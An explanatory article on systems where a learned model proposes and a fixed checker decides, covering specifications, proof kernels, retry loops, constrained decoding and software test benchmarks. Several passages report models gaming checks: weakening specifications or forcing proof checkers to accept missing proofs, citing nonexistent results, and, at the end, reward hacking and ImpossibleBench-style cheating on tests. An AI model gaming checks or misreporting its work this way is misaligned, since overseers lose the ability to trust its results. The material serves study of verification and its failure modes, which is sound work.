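# Letting AI models propose while fixed checks decide

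## What does it mean for a model to propose and something else to decide?

Many systems built on a learned model, such as a large language model, split a task in two. The model suggests something, like a proof, a piece of code, a payment or a movement of a robot arm, and something else decides whether the suggestion takes effect. Engineers do this because learned models produce bad suggestions as fluently as good ones, and the bad ones are often hard to recognize on sight.

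The arrangement has several names. *From Checker to Forecaster* (2026) calls it "proposal–authority separation" and traces the idea to the Simplex line of control systems, in which a trusted controller can take over from a higher-performing one that nobody fully trusts. Every version has a proposer and a decider. The *proposer* is the learned model, which suggests an answer, program or action but cannot put it into effect itself. The *decider* is whatever accepts or rejects the proposal. A *checker* is a decider that is a program, follows fixed steps and always gives the same result for the same input.

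*Managing the Stochastic* (Thompson, 2025) describes how this works in AI systems that produce software. The model generates an artifact, such as a source file, and a "guard" function examines it and returns a verdict with a message. If the guard accepts the artifact, the workflow moves to its next step. If the guard rejects it, the workflow stays at the current step, and the system adds the failed attempt and the message to the model's context for another try, up to a fixed number of retries. The system treats the model's output as an observation and acts only after the guard has accepted it.

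### A sorting program

Suppose a model writes a program that sorts lists of numbers, and a checker examines each output before other software uses it. The checker needs a *specification*, a precise statement of what an acceptable proposal must satisfy. An obvious first attempt is to require each number in the output to be at least as large as the one before. Given the list 1, 5, 2, the program returns 1, 2, 5, and the checker accepts this output.

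Now suppose the program returns an empty list whatever the input. The checker accepts that too, since an empty list has no items out of order.

Pucella (2009), in *Interfaces and Specifications*, takes students through the repair. Requiring only that a list of integers goes in and a list of integers comes out is far too weak, because a function that returns its input untouched satisfies it. Adding the order requirement rules that function out and still admits one that keeps the first element and drops the rest. What remains is to demand that the output be a permutation of the input, meaning the same elements, each occurring the same number of times. For an input x and an output y of length n, the full specification is then

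y₁ ≤ y₂ ≤ … ≤ yₙ, and for every value v, v occurs as often in y as in x.

A checker makes a *false acceptance* when it accepts a proposal that violates the specification, and a *false rejection* when it rejects one that meets it. A checker is *sound* if it never makes a false acceptance and *complete* if it never makes a false rejection. Either property is trivial to get alone, because a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

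A check can falsely reject an answer when a problem has several correct ones. Teaching material from Brown University gives the example of sorting a list of people by age. If two people are the same age, either may come first, so a test that expects one exact output can fail a correct program. Gyurova (2015), in *Efficient and Proven Verification of Unreliable Hardware Executions of Classic Algorithms*, treats false rejection as the lesser problem because her system recomputes any rejected answer on a slower, reliable machine, so only time is lost. Without such a fallback, a false rejection leaves the task undone.

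### Why checking can be easier than finding

This arrangement is most useful when checking an answer is easier than producing one. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, give the example of sudoku, which can be painstaking to fill in but takes seconds to check. Similarly, finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication.

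Gyurova measured how much faster checking an answer is than finding one for several standard problems. In her setting, the proposer is fast hardware running beyond its specifications, which sometimes corrupts results, rather than an AI model. A reliable machine checks its output. On instances of practical size, checking was about 35 times faster than solving for sorting, about 100,000 times faster for satisfiability (finding true-or-false settings that make a logical formula true), and about a million times faster for linear programming. The gap is smallest for sorting because sorting n numbers takes only on the order of n log n steps, compared with n for the check.

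Whether the gap exists in general is the question known as P versus NP: can a computer quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check? Most computer scientists believe the answer is no, as Basu and Sabin report, and the question was still open in late November 2026. Even if they are right, particular gaps could close. RSA, a widely used encryption system, relies on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers. On December 2, 2026, US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, though without an "immediate and widespread threat", according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. No AI company had publicly announced a way to crack RSA, according to Tangermann (2026), in *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, although that headline suggests otherwise. A fast factoring method would break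 RSA, but multiplication would still confirm the factors, however someone found them.

Many questions have no quick check. A satisfying assignment is easy to verify, but a claim that none exists needs a proof, and Gyurova left such claims out because producing or checking the proof is often slower than solving the original problem. Some proposals can't be checked at all when the decision is made. *From Checker to Forecaster* deals with strategic plans generated by a model, where only later events show which plan was good. The fixed part of such a system can control what evidence counts and how the scores are computed, but it cannot certify that a plan will work.

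### Where the idea comes from

Generate-and-test was a common design in early AI, in which one routine produced candidates and another rejected those that failed a test. A stricter version, in which the system is designed so that it cannot accept an untested candidate, comes largely from work on computer proof.

In 1972 Robin Milner developed a proof-checking program at Stanford called LCF (Logic for Computable Functions). Gordon's *From LCF to HOL* recounts two complaints about it. Stored proofs filled the memory, and users could not easily add to the fixed set of proof commands. From about 1973, Milner built a successor at Edinburgh that kept theorems but discarded the steps of their proofs. This raised the worry that a faulty command could declare something a theorem without proving it, since the system no longer held the proof.

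Milner made "theorem" a protected data type in a new programming language, ML. The only ready-made values of the type were axioms, and the only operations that produced new values were the logic's rules of inference. ML's type checker rejected any program that made a theorem another way. Users could then write any search strategies they liked, which Milner called tactics. A bad tactic might fail or run forever, but it could not create a false theorem as long as the axioms and rules were right and ML enforced the type. The University of Cambridge's *Publications on LCF and HOL* describes the resulting architecture, in which heuristic procedures must convert the proofs they find into basic inferences that a small trusted *kernel* can check.

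George Necula carried the idea from theorems to programs. His problem was how a computer can safely run code from an untrusted source, such as when an operating system runs someone else's network filter inside its own memory. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) presented the method, and *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) gave the fuller theory. The receiving computer, or host, publishes a safety policy, and the supplier sends the program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The host itself works out from the code the logical statement that the proof must establish, then checks the proof with a simple validator. If the proof holds, the host can run the program any number of times without further checks. Tampering with the code or the proof either makes validation fail or leaves a program that is still safe. The method did not sacrifice speed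 for safety, and Necula's hand-written filters ran ten times faster than equivalent ones in the interpreted language then in common use.

In both systems, the hard part, finding a proof, happens outside the *trusted base*, which is all the software, hardware and assumptions that must be right for the guarantee to hold. Necula's guarantee depends on the validator and the host's safety policy being right, and on the real processor behaving like the abstract machine in his theorem. The host does not need to trust the supplier, the supplier's compiler or the tool that found the proof.

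A language model can take the supplier's place without changing the logic. Freer and Subramanian (2026) make this point in *Lean*, about the proof assistant of the same name. They treat a person, a tactic and an AI system all as untrusted search, and Lean's main kernel, roughly 8,000 lines of code, checks what any of them produces. For the sorting program, the trusted base excludes the model and consists of the few lines of the checker, the software and machine that run it, and the connection that carries approved lists onward.

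### Three conditions

This kind of guarantee holds only if the specification matches what people meant, the checker is sound, and nothing can take effect without passing the check. Each of these conditions can fail in the sorting program example.

The empty list is a failure of the specification, which left out half of what sorting means. The checker worked correctly. The same problem occurs outside classrooms. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, asked language models to write programs together with machine-checkable proofs that the programs met given specifications. One specification was supposed to describe sorting a list and removing duplicates. It mentioned the elements of the input, but so badly that a model could return the empty list and prove that this was correct, and the proof checker accepted it. The team inspected a random sample of successful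 solutions by hand and found that roughly 9% of the specifications behind them were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from a different language. The benchmark was assembled partly by automatic translation, so these figures are a poor guide to specifications that an engineer writes with care. But they show that a success rate counted by a proof checker can include programs that don't do what people wanted.

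Proof-carrying code has the same limit by design. Necula's worked example is a routine that adds up the integers in a list, and his safety policy requires that it read only valid memory and return an integer. A routine that returned zero for every list would meet that policy, so a host that also wants the right total must require that too. Freer and Subramanian call the general problem "specification risk" and say no kernel can address it, since a kernel checks a proof against a stated theorem and can't check whether the theorem states what its author intended.

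Soundness fails when the specification is right but the checker does not enforce it. Suppose the specification requires the output to be a permutation of the input, but the checker compares the two lists as sets, ignoring repeats. For the input 5, 2, 2, it would accept the output 2, 5, 5, which is in order, has the right length and contains the same distinct numbers. Gyurova found the same confusion in formal verification tools' published examples, but there the error is in the specification. Both errors allow the same wrong list, but the first must be fixed in the checker and the second in the specification. The permutation check matters in practice, since most of the sorting errors she observed on her unreliable hardware were bad permutations.

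Expert review does not guarantee soundness either. HOL, a proof assistant descended from LCF, had rules for introducing definitions that Gordon said seemed "obviously correct". Then two people independently noticed that the rules could make the logic inconsistent. In some cases, a user could define a constant and then prove it equal to both true and false. Extra conditions on the rules fixed the problem.

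The remaining condition is that nothing can bypass the checker. If the model that wrote the sorting program can also write directly to the database that stores the sorted lists, it can store a list the checker never approved. The check also fails if someone can swap the program after approval. A subtler problem is that the program may be able to change what the checker reads. If the program empties the original list in memory and returns an empty list, and the checker reads the original only afterwards, the two lists match and the result passes even the full specification. To prevent this, the checker needs its own copy of the input that the program cannot change.

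The specification needs the same protection. Bursuc and colleagues list ways a model could pass the check without solving the problem, such as replacing the requirement with one that is always true or inserting a command that makes the proof checker accept a missing proof. They prevented the model from changing the specification and rejected any solution that contained such a command. They also anticipated that a model might open a comment in one block of its answer and close it in a later one, so that the checker would ignore the requirement in between, but no model tried this.

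### Kinds of decider

The checker in the example examines a single output each time the program runs. A decider can instead judge the program itself once, before anyone uses it. The common kinds of decider differ considerably in how far their approval can be trusted.

| Decider | What it does with the sorting program | What acceptance establishes | Same verdict every time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Checks each step of a proof that the program meets the specification | The program meets the specification for every input it covers | Yes |
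| Test suite | Runs the program on chosen inputs and examines the results | The program passed on those inputs | Usually; tests that depend on timing or random data can vary |
| Rule engine | Compares what the program tries to do with a list of rules, such as "no network access" | The program broke no rule; nothing about sorting | Yes |
| Person | Reads the code or tries it out | This reader found no reason to refuse | No |
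| Second model | Reads the code and produces a judgement | The judgement was favourable | No |

A "yes" in the last column means that the verdict is deterministic, but a deterministic verdict can still be wrong. The order-only checker, for example, accepts the empty list every time, on every machine. Repeatability helps a checker's maintainers reproduce a mistake, fix it and confirm the fix. It also helps a proposer that happens to find a gap, because the gap will still be there next time.

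People and learned classifiers are not deterministic in the sense that matters here. A reviewer may approve on Friday what she would have questioned on Monday. A language model acting as judge usually samples its answer, so two runs on the same program can produce different verdicts. Engineers can make a model give the same verdict each time it sees the same program, but that verdict still does not come from steps written to match a specification, and renaming a variable may change it.

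A check can use randomness and still be reliable if its chance of error has a known, small bound. UC Davis' *Lecture 11* describes a way to test whether two lists of n numbers, a and b, hold the same numbers by comparing the polynomials (x − a₁)(x − a₂)…(x − aₙ) and (x − b₁)(x − b₂)…(x − bₙ) at random points. If the lists hold different numbers, the polynomials can agree at no more than n − 1 points, so a point drawn at random from a set of S values misses the difference with probability at most (n − 1)/S. A larger set makes this probability as small as we like. Nobody has a comparable bound on the chance that a language model misjudges a sorting program.

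Under self-verification, the same model writes a plan and approves it, so proposing and deciding are not separate. *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026) contrasts this with a sensor-configuration system in which a small language model suggests configurations and a separate gate decides whether to release them. The gate releases a configuration only if its settings follow, under a fixed grammar, from the written requirement and a fact that the user supplies. Having a second model approve the plan also separates the two roles, though both models may miss the same errors, particularly if they learned from similar data.

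Real systems often combine several deciders. Thompson's catalogue of guards includes one that checks syntax, one that runs tests, one that checks the boundaries between parts of a program, one that waits for a person, and a composite that joins several guards. His formalism treats each as a function that returns yes or no with a message. This makes workflows easier to build but hides how different a human reviewer is from a syntax check. If every guard must accept, adding another can only reduce false acceptances and can only increase false rejections, provided the other guards' verdicts stay the same. A human reviewer's verdict may change, because someone who knows the tests have passed may read the code less closely.

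## How do a model and a checker find answers together?

A checker on its own only blocks bad proposals, but in a loop with a model it can also raise the share of tasks that the system finishes, because the model can try again after a rejection. Engineers commonly build this loop in four ways, which differ in what the checker returns to the model: nothing, an error message, a score, or a veto on each piece of text as the model writes it.

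### Sampling until one passes

The simplest loop asks the model for an answer, runs the checker, and starts again from scratch after a rejection. Suppose that each try is right with probability p, independently of the others, and that the checker is both sound and complete. All k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the loop succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that is right 5% of the time (p = 0.05) will find a correct answer at least once in 50 tries about 92% of the time. With a good enough checker and more computation, an unreliable model can replace a reliable one.

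In practice, tries are not independent. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) looked at Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, on 128 competition mathematics problems. The model solved the average problem 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them, but the solve rates measured for each problem imply only 61%. The average includes 44 problems that the model almost never solves, where ten tries are hardly better than one. Models also tend to fail on the same problems, so adding a different model helps less than it would if their failures were independent. Mixing Llama with Google's Gemma-7B gained 1.6 percentage points, compared with the five that independent failures would have given.

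### Why harder tasks need stricter checkers

Now suppose the checker passes every right answer and also a share b of the wrong ones. A single try produces an accepted right answer with probability p and an accepted wrong answer with probability (1 − p)b. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

p / (p + (1 − p)b).

The table applies this formula to three tasks. The last column gives how strict the checker must be for 95% of accepted answers to be right, found by rearranging the formula.

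| Chance that one try is right | Accepted answers that are right, if the checker passes 2% of wrong ones | Wrong answers the checker can pass, if 95% of accepted answers must be right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 1 in 19 |
| 5% | 72% | about 1 in 360 |
| 0.1% | 5% | about 1 in 19,000 |

The checker in the middle column is the same in every row. On a harder task, the model produces more wrong answers for each right one, so the checker has more chances to accept a wrong answer. When p, the chance that an answer is right, is small, the tolerable false acceptance rate b shrinks in proportion to it, so a task ten times as hard needs a checker about ten times as strict.

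More tries do not help with this. Iyengar proves that the chance of ending up with a right answer is the share above multiplied by the chance that the checker accepts anything at all. Extra tries raise only the second factor, towards 1. With 50 tries at the hardest task in the table, the loop returns a wrong answer about 62% of the time and a right one about 3%. With a perfect checker, it would return a right answer 5% of the time and otherwise nothing, which is much more useful.

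If wrong answers do damage, it can be better to stop early. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) let models retry short programming tasks until they passed a basic test suite, then used a much larger suite to check which accepted programs were correct. They assigned a benefit to each correct program and a penalty to each faulty one. Even if computing was free, the best number of tries was often below ten. For some weak models, it was zero when the penalty for a faulty program was larger than the benefit of a correct one.

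Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found the same pattern in mathematics. They grouped problems by how many tries a model needed before an automatic verifier accepted a solution. Human experts then rechecked a sample of the accepted solutions and judged 28% wrong where two tries had been enough, 35% where the model needed three or four, and 49% where it needed five to eight.

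The value of b depends on the model as well as the checker. In Iyengar's data, one set of programming tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. A stronger model's accepted programs are still more often correct, because it writes fewer wrong ones. But anyone who upgrades the model has to measure b again.

False rejections do less harm in this loop than false acceptances. If a checker rejects half of all right answers, the system needs about twice as many tries. False rejections become serious when the checker rejects every right answer to a problem, because more tries then won't help.

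### Sending back the error message

Sampling discards the checker's feedback on a failed attempt. The second kind of loop adds that feedback to the next prompt, as Thompson's guards do for software.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, proposed a general version for planning called LLM-Modulo. They argued that language models could not plan or check plans by themselves, but were good sources of candidate plans. In their tests, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal. On graph-colouring problems, where neighbouring points must have different colours, GPT-4 was no better at checking colourings than at producing them. Letting it criticize and revise its own answers gave worse results than taking its first answer, because it failed to recognize correct colourings and moved on to wrong ones.

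In LLM-Modulo, external "critics" check the candidates the model proposes. The system is sound if the critics are, but it finds a solution only if the model eventually proposes a correct one.

In *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) tested the design on 180 travel requests from the TravelPlanner benchmark and three kinds of task from the Natural Plan benchmark. A format critic first checks that software can read the plan. Other critics then check the constraints, such as whether a flight exists or a stay meets the hotel's minimum number of nights. A controller merges their objections into one message and sends it to the model with the original request and the failed plan. The loop ends when every critic accepts the plan or after ten rounds.

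| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o in the loop | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 8% | 24% | 4% | 25% |
| Trip planning | 3% | 40% | 39% | 47% |
| Meeting planning | 49% | 60% | 57% | 70% |
| Calendar scheduling | 56% | 83% | 73% | 89% |

These are large gains, though much smaller than the sampling formula predicts. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, scored 37% alone on calendar scheduling. At that rate, at least one of ten independent tries would succeed 99% of the time, but the loop reached 62%. The model evidently kept making related mistakes even after it received feedback on what was wrong.

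On calendar scheduling, GPT-4o-mini did consistently worse when the message said only that the proposed time did not work, but giving it just the first objection worked about as well as giving it all of them. Two changes to the loop helped more. Deleting options that a critic had already ruled out, such as a hotel with too long a minimum stay, raised GPT-4o's TravelPlanner score from 21% to 36%. Asking GPT-4o-mini for several solutions per round raised its calendar score from 62% to 87%. *TriFlow* (2025), using GPT-4o on the same 180 travel requests, split the work into retrieval, planning and up to eight rounds of refinement, and 91% of its plans passed. A low score in one loop is therefore weak evidence of what the same model could do in a better one.

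Gundawar and colleagues describe every output of their system as "guaranteed correct", which holds only for the requirements its critics check. In meeting planning, the goal is to see as many friends as possible, but the only critic apart from the format check looked for clashes of time and place, so it would accept a plan with one feasible meeting. The calendar benchmark's original grading code also rejected valid answers because it expected a single solution even where there were several, so the team had to rewrite it.

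### Do newer models still need an outside check?

Language models can now plan, though the claim that they cannot was reasonable for the models of early 2024. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new planning tasks from eight competition domains, some requiring plans of more than 1,000 steps. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 245. The best conventional planning program solved 234, though it ran on a single processor core and often needed only seconds.

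Part of the original case against the models was that their scores collapsed when researchers replaced meaningful names with arbitrary ones, which suggested that they were recalling plans rather than working them out. GPT-4 fell from 34% to 4% on the benchmark that Kambhampati's group used. In the newer test, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 245 tasks solved to 231. Memory may have helped it on four of the eight domains, which it recognized from their structure alone, but it did almost as well as before on the other four. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% without help on four datasets from the older benchmark, including one with disguised names.

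Travel planning is still harder. In *TREK* (2026), a newer and different travel benchmark, GPT-5.6 produced a fully acceptable itinerary for 46% of 533 solvable requests. About 95% of its plans contained no invented facts and 86% were physically possible, but only 51% met all of the traveller's stated and implied needs. An outside checker would help little with the implied needs unless someone wrote them down first.

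Language models' plans still need checking, even as the models get better at planning. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks, and Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through a separate validation program because a language model's plans aren't guaranteed to be valid.

It is less clear whether models can now do this checking themselves, because the available studies mostly cover small or older models. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked small open models whether candidate answers to planning questions were valid. The models' stated verdicts were right 50% of the time. A simple classifier that read the models' internal activations was right 66% of the time, so the activations contained relevant information that the models' answers did not reflect. Rao and colleagues had two language models recheck the mathematics solutions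 that their human experts had reviewed. The experts judged 49% of the solutions in the hardest group wrong, while one model flagged 24% and the other 13%.

Asking several models to judge an answer helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar examined eight language models judging answers to 500 mathematics problems, and at least six of the eight accepted a third of the wrong answers. Taking a majority vote of nine judgements instead of relying on one made almost no difference on these problems. On graduate-level science questions, where the judges' errors overlapped less, it helped by up to 4.8 percentage points. The strongest current models probably judge better than these did, but their wrong answers are also likely to be more convincing, so the problem may not disappear as models improve.

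### Evolving a population of candidates

Some checkers can return a score as well as a verdict, which lets a search build on candidates that improve on earlier ones even if they don't yet solve the problem. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in *Nature* in December 2023, works this way. The user supplies an evaluator, a program that runs each candidate and scores the result. The system shows a language model a few of the best programs so far and asks for a new one. The evaluator runs the new program, and if it works, the system adds it to a database from which it draws the next examples. The system keeps separate subpopulations of programs so that the search doesn't settle on one idea too early.

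One of FunSearch's targets was the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. The evaluator only has to check that no three points line up and count the points. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points; the previous record was 496.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, extended the method from single short functions to whole programs. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best earlier method, which applied a 1969 algorithm repeatedly, took 49. Anyone can confirm the result by expanding the formulas.

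The score guides every generation, so errors in it do more damage than errors in a final check. If a bug in the evaluator gives a useless program a high score, the system will keep that program and prompt the model to write similar ones.

### AlphaProof Nexus

Formal proofs fit this scheme badly because a proof is either complete or not. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus deals with this by keeping ranking separate from acceptance (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, May 2026).

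The basic version is a loop driven by error messages. It starts with a theorem written in Lean, with the placeholder "sorry" where the proof should go. Gemini 3.1 Pro edits the parts of the file that the user has marked as editable. After each turn, Lean compiles the file and returns any errors. If placeholders remain at the end of a session, the model adds a note with lessons from the session, and the next session starts from there. A final check confirms that the proof is complete and that the theorem has not changed.

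The full version runs many such provers on a shared pool of unfinished proofs. A cheaper language model compares these drafts for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and its rankings determine which ones the provers receive next. The provers can also hand smaller gaps to AlphaProof, an earlier DeepMind system trained to write Lean proofs. Poor rankings can waste money, but they can't make a false proof pass, because only Lean determines whether a proof passes.

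The team ran the full version on 353 open problems from the collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős, with up to 3,000 sessions for each. The system solved nine, including two that had been open for 56 years. Each solved problem cost a few hundred dollars, not counting the money spent on the 344 failures. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences.

A success rate this low requires an extremely strict checker. Suppose every session had submitted a finished but wrong proof to a checker that passed one wrong proof in a thousand. With 3,000 sessions per problem, each unsolved problem would have had a 95% chance of having a false proof accepted, and the nine real solutions would have been hard to pick out from more than 300 false ones.

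In failed attempts, the model often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved helper statement that restated the problem in slightly different words, even when the prompt told it not to. In other drafts, it presented unproved statements as known results from the literature, but the team found that these results did not exist. A tired human reader might miss a false citation, but Lean does not accept a proof with a gap.

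Experts on the team compared each solved statement with the original question to catch errors in the specifications. For Erdős problem 125, the first proof used a weaker reading of "density" than the question called for. The team corrected the statement, and the system proved the corrected version too. For the integer sequences, where Gemini had translated the conjectures into Lean, the system first had to prove that each formal definition gave the right opening terms.

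The basic version later solved all nine Erdős problems too. It cost less than the full version on most of them, but two to five times more on two of the harder ones. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) took the simple approach further with a single model that edits one file, gets Lean's errors after every edit and periodically summarizes what it has learned. On five of the Erdős problems, with the same Gemini model, one long attempt succeeded 82.5% of the time at $121 per success, compared with 76% at $317 for the full AlphaProof Nexus. On problem 125, however, the simpler system failed in all sixteen attempts, while the full version of AlphaProof Nexus succeeded.

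Small changes in how the model was connected to the checker had large effects on how many problems it solved. With the same model and a $20 limit per problem, h1 solved 69 of 100 university competition problems, while a loop that rewrote the whole proof after each round of errors solved 18. Results also depended on whether the model could decide when to stop. On 100 advanced algebra problems, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, solved 63 with its ordinary tools and 73 with h1's prompt and Lean tools. Even with h1's prompt and tools, it could give up or finish without submitting its proof to the final validator. The same model solved 83 in h1, which sends every submission to the validator and starts another round after every rejection.

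### Forbidding invalid output as the model writes

Constrained decoding checks the output as the model writes it, whereas the first three loops check a finished candidate. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. A separate program applies a grammar, such as the rules for a valid database query, and sets to zero the probability of every token that would break it. The system then rescales the remaining probabilities and picks the next token from those. If the program implements the grammar correctly and the model finishes before reaching its length limit, the output is always well formed on the first try.

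This works best for simple properties of form. A payment instruction can follow the grammar and still name the wrong amount. In principle, the rules could enforce much more. For the sorting task, they could allow only the smallest number not yet used, and the output would always be correct, but then the rules would be doing the sorting instead of the model.

Blocking tokens also changes which valid answers the model gives. Suppose a model begins its answer with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time. Only 1% of the answers that begin with A are valid, while all those that begin with B are. If the system samples whole answers and rejects the invalid ones, about 92% of the accepted answers begin with B. With constrained decoding, A is a legal first token because some valid answer begins with it, so 90% of the outputs begin with A, and the grammar then forces them into continuations to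 which the model gave very low probability. Park and colleagues analysed this distortion in a 2024 paper, *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, and proposed a sampling method that gradually corrects it.

Researchers disagree about how much this harms answers in practice. In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam and colleagues reported that models reasoned worse when they had to answer in a strict format, and that stricter formats generally did more harm. Some of the damage occurred because, in one test, the model put the answer field before the reasoning field, so it answered before working anything out. The company .txt, which makes constrained-decoding software, reran three of the tasks on a small Llama model with better-matched prompts and found slightly higher scores with the constraints than without. In *JSONSchemaBench* (2025), Geng and colleagues also found small gains of up to 4%.

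These results are consistent if the harm comes mostly from formats that leave no room for reasoning, and less from blocking tokens. The usual remedy is to let the model reason in free text and apply the grammar only to its final answer.

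## What do software tests catch and miss?

Programming is the most common use of this arrangement. A model writes code, which is accepted only if it compiles and passes a type checker and a set of tests.

A *compiler* translates source code into a form that a machine can run and rejects code that breaks the language's grammar. Many compilers include a *type checker*, which rejects code that uses the wrong kind of value, such as a name where a function needs a number. A type checker can establish fairly weak properties, but they hold for every possible run of the program. For the sorting program, it can establish that the output is a list of numbers but usually not that the list is in order. *Tests* can check almost any behaviour, but only on the inputs someone thought to try.

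Programmers can rarely test every input. A function that takes two 64-bit whole numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need about 10²² years to try them all. Random sampling finds common errors but usually misses rare ones. If a program fails on one input in 10,000, a thousand random tests will miss the error about 90% of the time. Programmers therefore pick inputs where they expect trouble, such as an empty list, and tend to miss the errors they didn't expect.

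*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a tool for building websites. The task was to change how Django passes a database password to another program through a text-only channel. The developers' fix converted the password to text first, but their test used only the password "secret", which is already text. Twenty-five patches from AI agents passed the test without the conversion, although they would fail on a password stored as a number. A type checker might have caught this if the code had declared the password's type, but Python, which Django is written in, doesn't require such declarations.

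### Wrong code that passes

HumanEval, a common benchmark for AI coding in 2023, is a set of 164 short Python problems with tests. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, which generates extra test inputs automatically. The extra tests exposed a significant amount of wrong code that had passed HumanEval's original tests. The extended benchmark has about 764 additional tests per problem, according to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026).

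SWE-bench, also from 2023, takes its problems from resolved issues, such as bug reports, in 12 open-source Python projects. The model has to change the project's code without seeing the tests. Some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, while others already pass and should keep passing. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 problems that engineers screened in 2024.

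The developers who fixed each issue in SWE-bench wrote its tests to check their own patch, not to separate every right patch from every wrong one. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes an issue with Django's function for making text safe to display in a web page. The fix also required changing a second function, which handles web addresses, but the developers tested only the first, so a patch that leaves the second one broken still passes.

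Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified in two stages. They first found lines of code that were related to each fix but that no test ran, and had a language model write tests for them. They then asked a model for plausible but wrong patches that would pass the existing tests, and added tests to reject those. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that the original tests had accepted, or about 20%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it to fifth place. Some rejections may be mistaken, since language models wrote the new tests and judged which patches were equivalent to the developers' fix, though the team did loosen tests that rejected valid alternatives.

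Other estimates are lower or slightly higher. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an earlier study of three systems in which 7.8% of accepted patches were wrong. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) compared patches by Claude Opus 4.8 with formal specifications and found that about a quarter of the accepted ones misbehaved on some inputs. The higher figures probably reflect more thorough searches for errors as well as different models, so they don't show that AI-written patches are getting worse.

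### Correct code that fails

Tests also reject correct code. OpenAI, which had created SWE-bench Verified, audited 138 of its 500 problems, choosing ones that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the problem description:

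| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require one particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions |
| Tests require behaviour that the description leaves out | 18.8% | The developers' patch fixed three issues and the tests cover all three, but the description covers one |
| Other | 5.1% | |

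OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to 82 problems, which means at least 16% of the 500 are flawed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its reference page, *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%.

Models nevertheless pass many of these problems. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* listed a best score of 97%, by Claude Opus 5, as of September 1, 2026. A model can't score that high without passing most of the 82 problems that OpenAI considered flawed. Models may pass some of them by guessing names correctly, but they probably pass many from memory, because the projects and their fixes are public and often end up in training data. GPT-5.2, for instance, solved 31 problems that OpenAI had thought almost impossible. On one of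 them, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the description did not require, and the model recalled in its written reasoning that Django had added the setting around version 4.1. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

So the same tests accept some wrong patches and reject some correct ones, and a patch can also pass because the model remembered it. Memory matters less when people use tests to judge patches in their own projects, since the model has usually never seen the answer. Weak and overly specific tests are still a problem there.

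### Passing the tests without doing the task

The wrong patches described so far could all be honest mistakes, but a search or training process that rewards passing tests will reward any way of passing them. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) describes a 1998 experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm was supposed to learn to land aircraft. It instead produced forces so large that they overflowed the simulator's arithmetic and counted as zero, which earned a perfect score. The paper also cites work from 2024 in which language models trained on simple tasks with exploitable scoring sometimes went on to rewrite their own reward function.

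To measure how often coding models do something similar, Zhong and colleagues made tasks that no honest solution can pass. They took 349 problems from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, and changed the tests to contradict the description. In the "one-off" version, they changed one expected result, so that a function meant to return 4, for example, had to return 5. In the "conflicting" version, they kept the original test and added a contradictory one, so that the function had to return both 4 and 5. They told the models to follow the description, leave the tests unchanged, and stop and explain if the tests were wrong. Any pass therefore broke the instructions, and they counted it as cheating.

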